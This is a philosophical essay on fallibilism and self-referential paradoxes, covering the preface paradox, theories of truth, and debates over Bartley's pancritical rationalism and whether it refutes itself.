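People who admit to being fallible often mean that they expect some of their beliefs to be false, which is a stronger claim than that each of them could be. In 1965 D. C. Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but, knowing she has made mistakes before, also believes that the book contains at least one mistake. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

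Suppose that the author's book contains 100 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. About five of them are probably false, and the chance that all 100 are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. She has good reason to believe each claim and even better reason to deny that they are all true. The paradox depends on the rule that anyone who rationally believes two things may also believe both together. The philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected this rule because small risks of error add up, as they do in this example.

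One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that a paradox is a set of plausible claims that cannot all be true, so if the author may hold such a set, it is unclear why anyone should try to solve a paradox. Kyburg could answer that the number of claims matters. If four claims cannot all be true, at least one of them has a 25% chance or more of being false, so it was not very secure to begin with. With 101 claims, none need have more than about a 1% chance of being false, which makes the larger set easier to accept.

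A stranger version of the case concerns logic itself. A student picks out what she takes to be the 100 logical truths on a list that also contains contradictions, and she expects to have made a mistake somewhere. If she has, one of her answers is a contradiction. If she hasn't, her answers are all necessarily correct, so her belief that she made a mistake is itself a contradiction. Either way, she believes something impossible, yet given her past marks, it seems quite right for her to expect a mistake.

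Suppose the author now prints her admission in the book as one more claim, "At least one claim in this book is false", which counts itself among the book's claims. If any of the other 100 claims is false, the sentence is true. If they are all true, the sentence is true if and only if it is false, which is a form of the liar paradox. So there is a 99.4% chance that she has written something true and a 0.6% chance that she has written a paradox. She could avoid the risk by writing "at least one of the *other* claims", which would just be false if the others were all true.

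Bertrand Russell apparently missed a case like this. As Kripke tells the story, Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore had said was true, his answer was paradoxical rather than false.

The risk of paradox rises as the number of other claims falls. It would be about 60% in a book with ten other claims, and paradox would be certain in a book with none. Rönnedal imagines a similar case, a believer whose only belief is that she is not infallible, where an infallible person is one whose beliefs are all true. If she is infallible, her belief is true, so she is not infallible. If she is not infallible, at least one of her beliefs is false. She has only one, so it is false, and she is infallible.

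Rönnedal also considers a stricter definition, on which an infallible person is someone who *could not* have a false belief. Then the believer is right to think that she is not infallible, as long as she could have believed something else and been mistaken. The contradiction returns only if this is the one thing she could ever believe, because her belief then amounts to "this belief could be false", which is the possible liar in the form of a belief. A fallibilist who says "I could be wrong" and has some other beliefs avoids this contradiction.

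Rönnedal also discusses, and rejects, the idea that nobody can believe that she is not infallible. The standard logic of belief implies this idea. That logic describes ideal believers, whose beliefs are consistent, who believe whatever follows from their beliefs, and who are never wrong about what they believe. If such a person believed that one of her beliefs was false, she would contradict herself.

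Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves that in logics of this kind, every sentence that nobody can believe is equivalent to a Moore sentence. The usual example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may well be true, but which a clear-headed person cannot believe. Yamada also proves that in S5, read as a logic of a single perfect knower, the sentences that nobody can know are exactly those that become false if someone announces them often enough. If a friend tells you, "It is raining and you don't know it", what she says is true until you hear it. So a self-refuting sentence in this sense can be true, and it does not have to refer to itself as the liar sentence does.

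None of this does fallibilism much harm. Saying that people are fallible does not make them infallible. The standard logic rules out the author's belief that her book contains a mistake, but only because it describes people who believe everything their beliefs imply, including that all their claims are true together. Rönnedal finds it very implausible that every real believer is like this.

### Levels and stages

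The liar paradox still needs an answer, and the best-known answers make it harder to talk about all claims at once. Tarski replaced the word "true" with a series of words. "True₁" applies only to sentences that contain no word for truth, "true₂" applies to sentences that contain at most "true₁", and so on. The sentence "this sentence is not true₁" then produces no contradiction. It contains "true₁", so "true₁" does not apply to it. The sentence is therefore correct, which makes it true₂.

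This is a serious loss for a fallibilist, because she can no longer apply her claim to itself. "Every belief could be false" contains the word "false", so it needs a level, and it can cover only beliefs below that level. She can add a second claim that covers the first, and a third that covers the second, but no claim in the series covers itself. She can still say of each claim, one level up, that it might be false.

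Kripke objects that people do not use the word "true" in this way. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, while Nixon says that everything Dean says about it is false. On Tarski's scheme, their remarks cannot both be about each other, because each would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has made at least one true statement about Watergate besides this remark, Nixon's remark is false.

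Rönnedal's preferred solution to his own paradox has a similar drawback. He suggests that "everything she believes" should not cover a belief that is itself about everything she believes. This stops the argument, but it also excludes the believer's only belief, and a fallibilist wants beliefs of that kind to count.

Kripke keeps a single word "true" and gives sentences their truth values in stages. "Snow is white" gets its value first, then "'snow is white' is true", and so on. A sentence is grounded if this process eventually gives it a value. The process never reaches the liar sentence or "this sentence is true", which isn't paradoxical, but nothing outside it settles whether it is true. A general claim gets its value at whatever stage its instances settle it, and one false instance is enough to make it false.

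If some belief is infallible, fallibilism is grounded and false. If no belief is infallible, whether fallibilism is grounded may depend on what makes a belief in it fallible. If only a wrong answer to the question of fallibilism itself would make that belief fallible, we may need the truth value of fallibilism in order to work out its truth value, and the process could get stuck. It is safer to say that the belief is fallible because people reached it by methods that have misled them about other things. Mistakes that have nothing to do with fallibilism, such as those about the weather or the date of a battle, can then settle the matter.

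Kripke's construction has another problem. The liar never becomes true in it, but nobody can say so in the language he constructs. If "the liar is not true" were true there, the liar would be true as well. Explaining this takes a richer language, and he admits that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the Liar Paradox*, complains that both theories deny truth to things we can easily prove, such as that the liar is not grounded. A fallibilist who explains the liar this way has beliefs about it that she cannot express in the language she was explaining. Those beliefs are presumably fallible too, but she needs the richer language to say so.

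The loss seems bearable, because it concerns the theory of truth and anyone who makes general claims about truth has to deal with it. General claims about knowledge need not lead to levels. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, constructs a system with a single word for knowledge, whose axioms cover every sentence of the language, including those that contain that word.

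### "Unprovable by any method whatsoever"

Smith and Stocks, in *Radical Logical Skepticism* (2026), draw a far more drastic conclusion from self-reference. They consider this sentence:

S: This sentence is unprovable by any method whatsoever.

If some method proved S, then S would be true, and so no method could prove it. So no method can prove S. But that is S itself, so we have just proved S by some method, which is a contradiction. Smith and Stocks conclude that the idea of justification collapses when applied to all methods at once, and that mathematics and science survive as useful local practices without ultimate grounding.

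The "methods" in this argument include perception, induction, testimony and intuition as well as formal proof. Including them makes the argument sound very general, but it also makes the argument fail. Testimony sometimes supports falsehoods, so if "provable" just means that some method supports the sentence, S could be provable and false, and the first step fails. If "provable" means that some method establishes the sentence beyond error, the first step works, but the last one fails because the argument about S is itself fallible reasoning. To get a contradiction, we need one meaning of "provable" that makes both steps work.

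Smith and Stocks consider the charge that they equivocate, and answer that for any narrower notion of provability there is a matching sentence. Such a sentence does exist, but it need not be paradoxical. For example, "No witness supports this sentence" is true if no witness supports it and false if one does.

The narrower notion of a valid informal proof does cause trouble. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion, whether or not anyone is certain that it is valid, and the argument about S looks like a valid proof. Weaver discussed this version in 2010 and gave up the principle that whatever is provable is so. He argues that justifying the principle would be circular, because we would have to assume that all proofs are correct, including those that use it. He also gives up the law that every statement is either true or not true, at least for statements about provability. With both changes,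 he can describe a formal system for reasoning about proof and show that it does not lead to 0 = 1.

The drawback is that nobody can prove that human reasoning as a whole is consistent. But Weaver regards this as fortunate, since such a proof would bring the paradox back. A fallibilist should have no trouble accepting this limit.

Even without a solution, the collapse would not follow. When plausible premises lead to a contradiction, at least one of them is false, and here the premises about provability are the obvious candidates. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports little agreement on which principles should govern "absolute provability", meaning provability that isn't tied to a particular system. It would be rash to give up all justification to save such disputed principles.

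Smith and Stocks reply to every proposal of this sort that whoever rejects a premise, or restricts what S can mean, must use some method to do it, and that this method needs a justification too. But this is the old demand that every justification have a further justification, and S adds nothing to it. They also don't claim to have justified their conclusion. They call it a "paradoxical demonstration" that also undermines itself, which leaves a doubtful reader with no particular reason to accept it. They end by recommending that we treat all reasoning as local and provisional, and fallibilists could agree with most of that without considering S.

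## The claim that everything is open to criticism, applied to itself

Bartley's answer to the *tu quoque* relies on applying a position to itself. He described a rationalist who holds every position open to criticism, including the position that every position is open to criticism. She resembles a fallibilist who thinks fallibilism could be wrong, and she faces a similar paradox.

Bartley first called this view comprehensively critical rationalism and later pancritical rationalism. He presented it in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) and defended it, mainly against John Post, in an appendix to the second edition (1984). Speranza (2015) reproduces the appendix with small changes.

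### Criticism without support

Bartley thought rationalists got into trouble by treating criticism as a search for justification. On the traditional view, as he describes it, people examine an idea by trying to derive it from some authority, and they reject it if they can't. David Hume, for example, took sense observation as his authority. He could dismiss the immortal soul because nobody can derive it from observation, but to his dismay, scientific laws and other people's minds failed the same test.

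Justifying the authority itself is a further problem, because any justification appeals to something else, which has to be justified in turn. This could go on without end, so people stop somewhere. But if the only way to criticize an idea is to ask for its justification, nobody can criticize the stopping point, and it becomes a dogma. Everyone who argues then seems to need a dogma, as the irrationalist had been saying.

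Bartley replied that people can criticize an idea without deriving it from an authority. Suppose a theory is that all planets move in ellipses. Mars is a planet, so it should move in an ellipse. If astronomers find that it doesn't, then either the theory is false or Mars isn't a planet, or both. The astronomers' reports need not be certain for this criticism to work. They conflict with the theory and, for now, seem less doubtful than it does. If somebody later doubts the telescope, people can examine the reports in the same way. Since nobody has tried to prove anything, there is no chain of proofs that has to end somewhere.

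A person can then hold a position rationally without any support for it, provided that she keeps it open to criticism and it has survived criticism so far. How she came to hold it does not matter. Diller (2015), in *Pancritical rationalism*, notes that Bartley saw nothing wrong with adopting pancritical rationalism by tossing yarrow stalks, a Chinese method of divination. Diller prefers Popper's version, in which taking other people's arguments seriously is a moral decision. He adds that Popper had already written in 1945 that any assumption can in principle be criticized. So the main difference between Bartley and Popper is that Bartley does without the leap of faith.

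Bartley hoped this would stop the *tu quoque*, the irrationalist's complaint that the rationalist, too, has a commitment he will not submit to reason. The pancritical rationalist can answer that she has no such commitment. Her rationalism lacks support, but so does everything else she believes, and she will listen to objections to all of it. Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, quotes Bartley's comparison with a democracy, which can vote to abolish itself. In the same way, a pancritical rationalist could give up her rationalism in response to a good argument.

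If it turned out that she could not hold her rationalism open to criticism after all, the irrationalist could say "you too" again.

### Bartley's version of the paradox

Post argued in 1972 that pancritical rationalism refutes itself. Bartley later constructed a simpler version of the argument, using two claims:

A: Every position is open to criticism.

B: Claim A is itself open to criticism.

The argument takes "open to criticism" to mean that somebody could show the position to be false.

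1. A is itself a position, so A implies B.
2. So anyone who showed that B is false would also show that A is false.
3. But anyone who showed that A is false would prove that A is open to criticism, which is B.
4. So anyone who showed that B is false would prove that B is true. Nobody can do that, so nobody can show that B is false.
5. So B is not open to criticism.
6. B is a position, so A is false.

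If this argument works, A is false and B is true, because the argument is itself a successful criticism of A. Unlike the liar paradox, it does not end in a contradiction. Post called such results "veridical paradoxes", the logician W. V. Quine's term for surprising arguments whose conclusions are true. (For example, a man can turn twenty on his fifth birthday if he was born on 29 February.) Kvasz and Zeleňák's argument against fallibilism had much the same structure. Its infallible proposition, "F is fallible", corresponds to "A is open to criticism", the position that nobody can criticize here.

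If "open to criticism" means that somebody could show the position to be false, though, A was never tenable, because nobody could show that 2 + 2 = 4 is false. Even "some position is open to criticism" is beyond criticism in this sense, because anyone who showed it to be false would have criticized a position. People who have never heard of pancritical rationalism would have to accept these counterexamples, so B is only one among many. It is the most embarrassing one for Bartley, because B is what his rationalist says about her own position when she answers the irrationalist.

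### Post's formal version

Post's own argument, as Bartley reports it in the appendix that Speranza reproduces, uses a relation between statements. Let P(S, X) mean that S is a potential criticism of X, a statement that would count against X if it were correct. Let R(X) mean that X is rational and non-inferential, so that a rational person may accept X without inferring it from something else. Post took pancritical rationalism to be the view that every statement of this kind is open to criticism and has survived it. He then used two statements, of which the first is now the general thesis:

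B: Every rational, non-inferential statement has a potential criticism. In symbols, ∀X (R(X) → ∃S P(S, X)).

C: B has a potential criticism. In symbols, ∃S P(S, B).

He also needed two premises:

- Premise 1: Whatever criticizes C also criticizes B. In symbols, ∀S (P(S, C) → P(S, B)).
- Premise 2: Nothing that criticizes B criticizes C. In symbols, ∀S (P(S, B) → ¬P(S, C)).

The case for premise 1 is that B implies C, as long as B is itself rational and non-inferential, so anything that counts against C counts against B. The case for premise 2 is that a criticism of B is an example of the very thing that C claims to exist. It therefore confirms C and cannot count against it. The rest is short:

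1. Suppose that some statement S criticizes C.
2. By premise 1, S criticizes B.
3. By premise 2, S does not criticize C, which contradicts step 1.
4. So nothing criticizes C.
5. If C is rational and non-inferential, C is a counterexample to B, and B is false.

Post added that C is nevertheless demonstrably true. This seems right if his argument works, because the argument is then a criticism of B.

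Someone could avoid step 5 by denying that C is rational, but then her theory of rationality would leave out a statement she can prove. Post summed up this choice in what he called a "Gödelian theorem": every theory of rationality in a certain class, which includes Popper's and Bartley's, is either inconsistent when applied to itself or incomplete.

She could also avoid step 5 by saying that C is rational but inferential, because people infer it from B. C would then fall outside the thesis and would not undermine it. David Miller later based his defence of Bartley on a similar idea.

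### The comparison with Gödel

In 1931 Gödel proved that a consistent formal system leaves some arithmetical truths unproved if it contains enough arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms. For each such system, he constructed a sentence G that in effect means "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, and would contradict itself. So a consistent system does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

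Post's argument resembles this in more than name. In both cases, applying a notion (provability or criticizability) to a theory that is supposed to capture it reveals a true statement that the theory misses. The gap also returns after attempts to repair it one statement at a time. Adding G to the axioms produces a system that misses another truth. Similarly, Bartley could exempt C and claim only that every *other* rational, non-inferential statement has a potential criticism. By the same reasoning, nobody could then criticize the statement that this new claim has a potential criticism, and that statement is not exempt.

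But Bartley could close Post's gap in one step by exempting all statements about what is open to criticism, though his theory would then no longer apply to itself. By contrast, adding axioms cannot close Gödel's gap if a machine could list them and the system remains consistent.

Gödel's result is also much more secure than Post's. Gödel worked with an exact definition of proof and showed that arithmetic can express it. Post's result depends on two premises he assumed about a loose notion of potential criticism. These premises are plausible, but they are not definitions, so calling the result a "theorem" somewhat overstates it.

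### Bartley's replies

The paradox did not surprise Bartley, who had discussed the possibility with Popper in 1961 while writing the book. His replies to Post vary a good deal in quality.

One of them is that the two premises yield Post's result whatever A, B and C happen to be. This is true. Put "the streets are wet" for B and "it is raining" for C, and it follows from the premises that nothing could count against its raining. But every valid argument works regardless of its subject. What matters is whether the premises are true, and Post had reasons for them that do not apply to the weather. (Bartley also thought that the premises prove C itself, which seems to be a slip. If no statement criticized any other, both premises would hold and C would be false.)

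Bartley also complained that Post had reversed his thesis. Bartley had meant that people may rationally hold any position that is open to criticism and has survived it. Post took him to mean that people may rationally hold *only* such positions. The first claim does not imply the second, and Post's B follows only from the second.

Bartley admitted that he had sometimes been careless about this, and that Post's reading was fair. He preferred the weaker claim because he wanted to replace an impossible requirement, that rationalists justify everything, with one that people can meet. But the weaker claim does not imply that dogmatists are irrational, since openness to criticism might be only one of several ways to be rational. Nor does it remove the paradox, because Bartley also held that *all* positions are open to criticism, and he recognized that this is enough to produce the version with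 A and B.

Bartley's position was stronger when he said that his theory was about people. He did not believe in the Christian God, but he was embarrassed by the "village atheist" who denies God's existence dogmatically. He thought the village atheist's statement was accurate but rigidly held, and that only the way of holding it was rational or irrational. Susan Haack similarly took "fallible" to describe people rather than propositions.

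Post had also required that we be able to state a potential criticism of any statement we call criticizable. Bartley objected that nobody in Newton's day could have stated Einstein's theory, which turned out to be an important criticism of Newton's. In a later paper Post accepted both points and rewrote his argument to be about when a person holds a position rationally, which brought the paradox back.

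Bartley's preferred answer was that such paradoxes arise in any ordinary language that contains words like "true", as Tarski had shown, and that levels of language or some other technique will remove them. He even thought that the possibility of such a technique makes B criticizable, because it gives people a way to attack the argument that B is beyond criticism. That doesn't seem to follow, since someone who finds a flaw in that argument has not yet criticized B. It is also unclear why the paradox needs such a technique, since it ends in a false generalization and not in a contradiction.

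Post had expected an appeal to levels. He objected that a theory about all theories has more content than a theory about all *other* theories. It is therefore more open to refutation, which is what critical rationalists say they want theories to be. Bartley answered with an example from astronomy. The hypothesis that planets move in circles has more content than the hypothesis that they move in ellipses, because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. But observation refuted the circular hypothesis, and it would be absurd to reject the elliptical one for having less content.

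This is a good answer to the objection as Post put it. But if Bartley adopted levels, A could no longer apply to itself, just as the fallibilist's claim could not, and he needed A to apply to itself to answer the irrationalist.

Post's own suggestions were no better. According to Bartley, Post thought that a follower of Quine could give up the rule that a false conclusion makes at least one premise false, so that a criticism of B would no longer be a criticism of A. Bartley replied that Quine had never proposed this as a way out of the paradoxes, and that without the rule no rational argument would be left. Post also recommended Lakatos's theory of science, in which scientists protect the core of each research programme from refutation. Bartley pointed out that every dogmatist also has a core protected in this way.

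Bartley's best reply, which he kept in reserve, supposes that B really is beyond criticism. Even then, B could not serve as the dogma at which his opponents thought every argument has to stop. It has too little content to support a creed, nobody adopted it on faith, and no one needs it to stop a regress. An irrationalist could still say that both sides now have something that nobody can refute. But B is irrefutable because refuting it would prove it, whereas the irrationalist protects his creed only by refusing to listen to criticism.

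This reply gives up A as it stands. Bartley said that he would keep the words and stress what he had meant by them, that nobody has to exempt anything from criticism in order to argue. But this is a different, weaker claim, and B is not a counterexample to it. The weaker claim is also enough to answer the *tu quoque*, which assumed that everyone must make a dogmatic commitment for logical reasons.

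### Whether B is a position of its own

David Miller, another defender of Popper's philosophy, tried to keep A by denying that B is a position. In a 1994 book, he argued that B is merely a statement that follows from A and that nobody has to adopt separately. Testable claims often have untestable consequences. For example, "there is a white raven on that fence" is easy to check, and it implies "there is a white raven somewhere", which no observation could refute. This doesn't count against the first claim. Similarly, Miller thought, a critic can attack A, and it doesn't matter that B can't be criticized separately.

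In a 2002 reply, Cíntora called this distinction ad hoc, merely a device for avoiding the paradox. Miller had given no general rule for telling positions from mere statements. Cíntora also argued that people cannot escape the paradox by choosing not to hold B, because what follows from A does not depend on what anyone chooses. His most important objection was that if a rationalist may leave one of her central assumptions closed to criticism, an irrationalist may do the same.

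Miller's point about consequences is sound, and he did not need the paradox to discover it, but it does not help with B. That there is a raven somewhere in the world is an incidental consequence that nobody asked about, whereas the irrationalist asks whether rationalism itself is open to criticism. The pancritical rationalist has to answer, and her answer is B, so B seems to be a clear case of a position.

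Cíntora concluded that the best option was Popper's original view, with its small amount of faith in reason.

### What "open to criticism" has to mean

All these replies, apart from some of Bartley's remarks, leave the meaning of "open to criticism" much as it was, although the paradox depends on that meaning. Bartley denied that "criticizable" means "possibly false", because he believed that there are necessary truths and that people can criticize them. Someone might object that a proof does not prove what its author set out to prove, that a definition needs changing, or that a theorem is clumsy. He added that Kant had given privileged status to Newton's physics, Euclid's geometry and Aristotle's logic, and that other theories have since displaced all three.

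Lee Kelly goes further in the blog post *A Pancritical Paradox?*, where he thinks the paradox amounts to little more than the observation that tautologies cannot be false. He compares the pancritical rationalist to a Christian who is willing to hear arguments against the existence of God. The Christian can listen to them, although he would no longer be a Christian if he accepted them. Kelly thinks people can likewise consider arguments against logic, although they could not accept them and remain rationalists.

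If all of this counts as criticism, the paradox disappears, because a critic can complain that B is vague or useless without showing that it is false, and so without refuting A or confirming B. But in this broad sense every statement is open to criticism, since people can complain about the wording of anything. The irrationalist wanted to know whether the rationalist would consider that her view might be *wrong*, and inviting complaints about its wording does not answer him. Bartley himself wrote that criticizing a large range of statements consists mainly in trying to show that they are false.

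Taliga found a more direct solution in 2022, which Cíntora quotes at length. Bartley had assumed that a critic of B argues that B is false, and had then reasoned as if B were false, but such an argument can fail. If "open to criticism" means only that someone can argue that a position is false, there is no paradox. Suppose a critic argues that pancritical rationalists dodge every objection, so that nothing could count against A. This argument against B cannot be sound, for the reasons Bartley gave, but the critic can still put it forward and others can examine it, so B is open to criticism even though it is true.

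The same idea is a problem for Post's second premise. If the statement "nothing could count against B" were correct, where B is now Post's general thesis, C would be false, so the statement is a potential criticism of C. Since B implies C, it is also a potential criticism of B. But premise 2 rules out any statement that criticizes both. Post could save the premise by counting only criticisms that could be correct, but then he would again be requiring that somebody could show the position to be false.

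Taliga thought this requirement was bad anyway, because nobody can show that a true statement is false, so no true statement would be criticizable. He also thought it would suit only people whose goal is truth or knowledge. He proposed a new definition: a statement is criticizable if and only if people can derive consequences from it to find out whether those consequences conflict with the values they prefer. To do this, people must have at least one value, understand the statement, derive consequences from it, compare them with the value and see the result.

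B then amounts to the claim that people can do all this with A. One consequence of B is that people can understand A. Somebody who values truth can check whether people do understand it, and will find no conflict. Nobody could show that B is false even now, but the new definition requires only that people can carry out the check, whatever the result. So B is criticizable and no longer a counterexample to A. Cíntora grants that this removes the paradox, but thinks the definition permits too much.

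Taliga's definition has little to do with fallibilism, because someone who could not be wrong about something could still draw consequences from it and compare them with her values. Some of Bartley's remarks suggest a definition closer to the original idea. He wrote that, for a large class of statements, holding one open to criticism means guessing that it may be wrong and that someone may one day produce an effective criticism that nobody can yet imagine. We could therefore call a position open to criticism if nobody has established beyond any possibility of error that it is true.

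With this definition, B is the claim that nobody has established A beyond error. We can prove B in much the same way as "F is fallible": if somebody had established A beyond error, A would be true, and then nobody would have established any position beyond error, including A. The paradox returns only if this proof establishes B beyond error, and a fallibilist can refuse to accept that it does, as she did with the sentence R. B is then true, well supported and still open to criticism, as is "2 + 2 = 4", since people make mistakes in arithmetic too. A may still be false, because "I exist" looks like a position about which nobody could be mistaken, but that counterexample, which comes from Descartes, doesn't depend on applying A to itself.

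## Whether passing the test means anything

Even if Taliga is right that a rationalist can consistently hold that every position, including this one, is open to criticism, the claim may be empty. "Either it will rain tomorrow or it won't" is consistent, but it gives us no information about tomorrow's weather.

### A defender who cannot lose

John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's in London, pressed this charge against Bartley. In *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969), he asked whether anyone can hold rationalism in a way that meets rationalism's own requirements. His worry about A, the claim that every position is open to criticism, was roughly this:

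1. Suppose that someone makes a good objection to A.
2. The objection shows that A is open to criticism.
3. So the defender of A can welcome it as one more example of what she has been saying.
4. She can do the same with every good objection, and she need not worry about bad ones.
5. So she cannot lose the argument, and the fact that she hasn't lost it tells us nothing about A.

The conclusion does not follow, because an objection can both illustrate and refute a general claim. Suppose someone claims that every rule has an exception, and a critic finds a rule with none. The claim itself then has an exception, so it fits its own description, but it is still false. Similarly, if "2 + 2 = 4" is beyond criticism, A is false, and it doesn't help the defender that A has turned out to be criticizable.

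Watkins himself thought that A was simply false, and he took care to add that he was not calling it paradoxical. This sits awkwardly with the complaint that its defender cannot lose. Perhaps the complaint is fairer to a certain kind of debater, who thanks each critic for the illustration and carries on as before. (In a footnote, Watkins also asked why Bartley took the critic to be an "irrationalist".)

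The charge does hold for B, the claim that A is open to criticism. Bartley's own paradox showed that nobody can refute B, so its survival means nothing. This is awkward for Bartley, because his rationalist relies on her positions having survived criticism.

Watkins also had a counterexample to A, which *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism* (Lam, 2007) takes from a 1971 paper. The counterexample is the claim, itself written in exactly nineteen words, that somebody wrote at least one English sentence of exactly nineteen words before 1980. Anyone who counts its words can see that it is such a sentence. Unlike "2 + 2 = 4", it is not a necessary truth, since English might never have existed, but it is hard to imagine what a critic could say against it.

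Lam reports two replies to counterexamples of this kind. Gerard Radnitzky, a follower of Popper, argued that even "2 + 2 = 4" is false if "plus" means physically putting things together and the things are drops of mercury, which can merge. This changes the subject, because people who assert the sum are not talking about mercury. David Miller, another follower of Popper, gave a better reply. He pointed out that people have ways of checking such statements, and that A does not require that any criticism succeed. But this makes "open to criticism" mean little more than "possible to check", even when the check can have only one correct result.

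Still, a reader who has not yet counted Watkins's words takes a small risk, because for all she knows there are eighteen. Whether a check is a real test seems to depend on what the checker could have found, given what she knew beforehand. If so, someone can test a statement that was never going to fail.

### Giving up the critical attitude

Bartley accepted that a good argument could talk a rationalist out of her rationalism. Hauptli asks what would happen next:

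1. A pancritical rationalist holds everything open to criticism, including her own commitment to criticism.
2. So she must allow that somebody might produce a successful criticism of this commitment, and that she would then have to give it up.
3. She must also treat every criticism as tentative, and be ready to withdraw it if somebody finds a fault in it.
4. But once a criticism has persuaded her to give up the critical attitude, she no longer has any commitment to reviewing things, including that criticism.
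5. So she does not hold that criticism tentatively, although step 3 requires it.

Hauptli sees three options for the pancritical rationalist. She can accept that some criticism is final. She can insist that people give up the critical attitude only provisionally, which to Hauptli means that they never really give it up. Or she can admit that nobody can criticize the critical attitude. He thinks that each option puts a limit on criticism, and that she should therefore abandon pancritical rationalism, at least in its present form.

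Bartley's comparison with a democracy that votes to abolish itself is a good test of step 4. After such a vote, people have no more elections in which to change their minds. But that doesn't make the vote any less democratic, and a constitution that forbade it would take one decision away from the voters. The rule that voters may reverse any decision applies to democracies, and the country is no longer one. Similarly, the rule that all criticism is tentative no longer applies to the convert, because she stopped being a pancritical rationalist when she accepted the argument, which she had until then examined as critically as any other.

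She is also better placed than the country, which can no longer vote to bring elections back. She can still think, and dropping the policy of reviewing everything does not commit her to reviewing nothing. Suppose she decides that constantly questioning her marriage is ruining it, and concludes that some things should not be open to question. A year later, she may well notice that her argument applied only to marriages.

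Some conversions do stop a person from ever reviewing her beliefs again. A pancritical rationalist might join a sect that forbids doubt, and then Hauptli would be right that she will not correct her mistake. But she ran this risk because she was open to persuasion, so it is hard to see how running it shows that she was closed. *No dilemma for pancritical rationalism* (2009), a reply to Hauptli, also finds two gaps in his argument. Still, his case does suggest that a person who may lose the habit of criticism should want other people around who have kept it.

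### Rational by one's own values

When Lakatos called Bartley's position empty, he was asking what form the criticism might take. Popper had specified one, as Diller points out in *Pancritical rationalism*. He thought that rational criticism always tries to derive an unacceptable conclusion from the claim under attack. According to Lam, Bartley listed four ways to criticize a theory: test it against experience, compare it with its rivals, ask whether it solves the problem it addresses, and check it for consistency.

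Critics such as Post and Cíntora have applied several of these to pancritical rationalism itself, so it is not empty in quite the way Lakatos feared. But "unacceptable" leaves open whose acceptance is required.

Cíntora uses this gap to argue against Taliga, who calls a statement criticizable if people can check its consequences against the values they prefer. Cíntora imagines a present-day creationist who reads Genesis as literal history. He examines his belief, finds that a great deal of scientific evidence contradicts it, and explains away each objection with an ad hoc hypothesis. If we object to this method, he replies that he doesn't care about simplicity and has nothing against ad hoc hypotheses. He values agreement with the biblical text most, and by that standard his belief has survived severe criticism.

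Cíntora thinks Taliga would have to call this man rational, along with a flat-earther or a Caligula with a coherent set of values. Only people who keep ignoring objections without trying to answer them would count as irrational.

Taliga could reply that he was defining "criticizable", and that a criticizable belief can still be a bad one. But Bartley's only further requirement is that the belief survive criticism, and the creationist thinks his has. Cíntora expects a different reply, that the creationist is wrong but not irrational, and asks in what sense he would be wrong. The obvious answer is that the world is much older than he thinks, but that is a fault in his belief, and the rationalist wanted to criticize how he holds it.

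There is such a fault, and we can describe it without appealing to values he rejects. Whatever geologists had dug up, he would have announced that his belief had survived, so his announcement is worth no more than the "yes" in the fortune-teller's crystal ball. He may call himself rational, but nobody else has any reason to be impressed that his belief survived.

Cíntora suggests that a firmer test of a scientific theory is whether it makes novel predictions that turn out to be correct. He cites the philosopher Mario Alai, who requires that the predicted facts played no essential part in building the theory, were improbable beforehand, and differ in kind from the facts that did play such a part. The creationist's hypotheses don't meet these requirements, because he designs each one to fit an objection he has already heard. Cíntora admits that for Taliga, caring about novel predictions is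 just one preference among many.

### Saying in advance what would count as losing

The creationist could announce beforehand that agreement with Genesis comes first and still win every time. For winning to mean anything, he would also have to name something that might actually happen and that he would accept as a defeat, and we can ask the same of a rationalist.

*Two Concepts of Rationality* (2010), which defends a version of Popper's view, says that people might reasonably stop treating argument as a good way to solve problems if somebody could show that it leads inevitably to paradoxes. This is a real condition for defeat, but "inevitably" makes it very hard to meet. Philosophers have been trying to solve the liar paradox for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a solution, but they have not given up arguing, and each can hope that the next proposal will work. A rationalist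 who wants her view to be open to defeat should also say how many failures she would accept before giving it up.

In *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* (2012), Joseph Agassi, a former student of Popper's, divides critical rationalism into two theses: that logic is binding, and that refuting mistakes is enough to make knowledge grow. The second thesis is a conjecture and could be false. Agassi looks for evidence in history, and he thinks the medieval scholastics count against it. They were critical, but they worked within a framework that they did not allow anyone to criticize, and they made no progress.

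He suggests amending the thesis so that it calls for as much criticism as possible. The amended thesis is somewhat weaker than the original because it no longer covers people who criticize only some things. Historians could still test it by looking for a community that criticized everything and learned nothing.

Agassi then describes critical rationalism in a way that would remove this risk. He writes that criticism *is* intellectual progress, not a cause of it. If so, scholastics who refuted one another made progress by definition, and no historical discovery could count against the thesis. He adds that people can challenge this conception of progress, but the dispute would then be about what to call progress, and historians could no longer help settle it.

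Agassi notes that Popper had an answer to how much risk is enough, but only for science, where the risk depends on how likely some feasible experiment is to refute the theory. Popper accepted weaker kinds of criticism in history and philosophy, and nobody has a comparable measure for those.

### A class of beliefs that cannot go wrong

A fallibilist who admits that she could be wrong about fallibilism should likewise be able to describe what being wrong would look like. The obvious candidate is a class of beliefs that cannot be wrong. "True beliefs" would be such a class in a sense, but a useless one, because people would need to know which beliefs were true before they could identify its members. The class needs a mark that people can recognize beforehand. It must also contain more than beliefs like "I exist", which the fallibilist has already conceded.

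A proposition can seem self-evident and still be false. *Two Concepts of Rationality* uses an example to reply to the many philosophers who have thought that anyone who understands certain simple propositions thereby knows that they are true. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that included this one: for every property, there is a set of the things that have it. It is hard to see how this could be false, but Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction. He considered the property of not being a member of oneself. By the axiom, there is a set of all the sets that have this property. If that set is a member of itself, it has the property, so it is not a member of itself. If it is not a member of itself, it has the property, so it is a member of itself.

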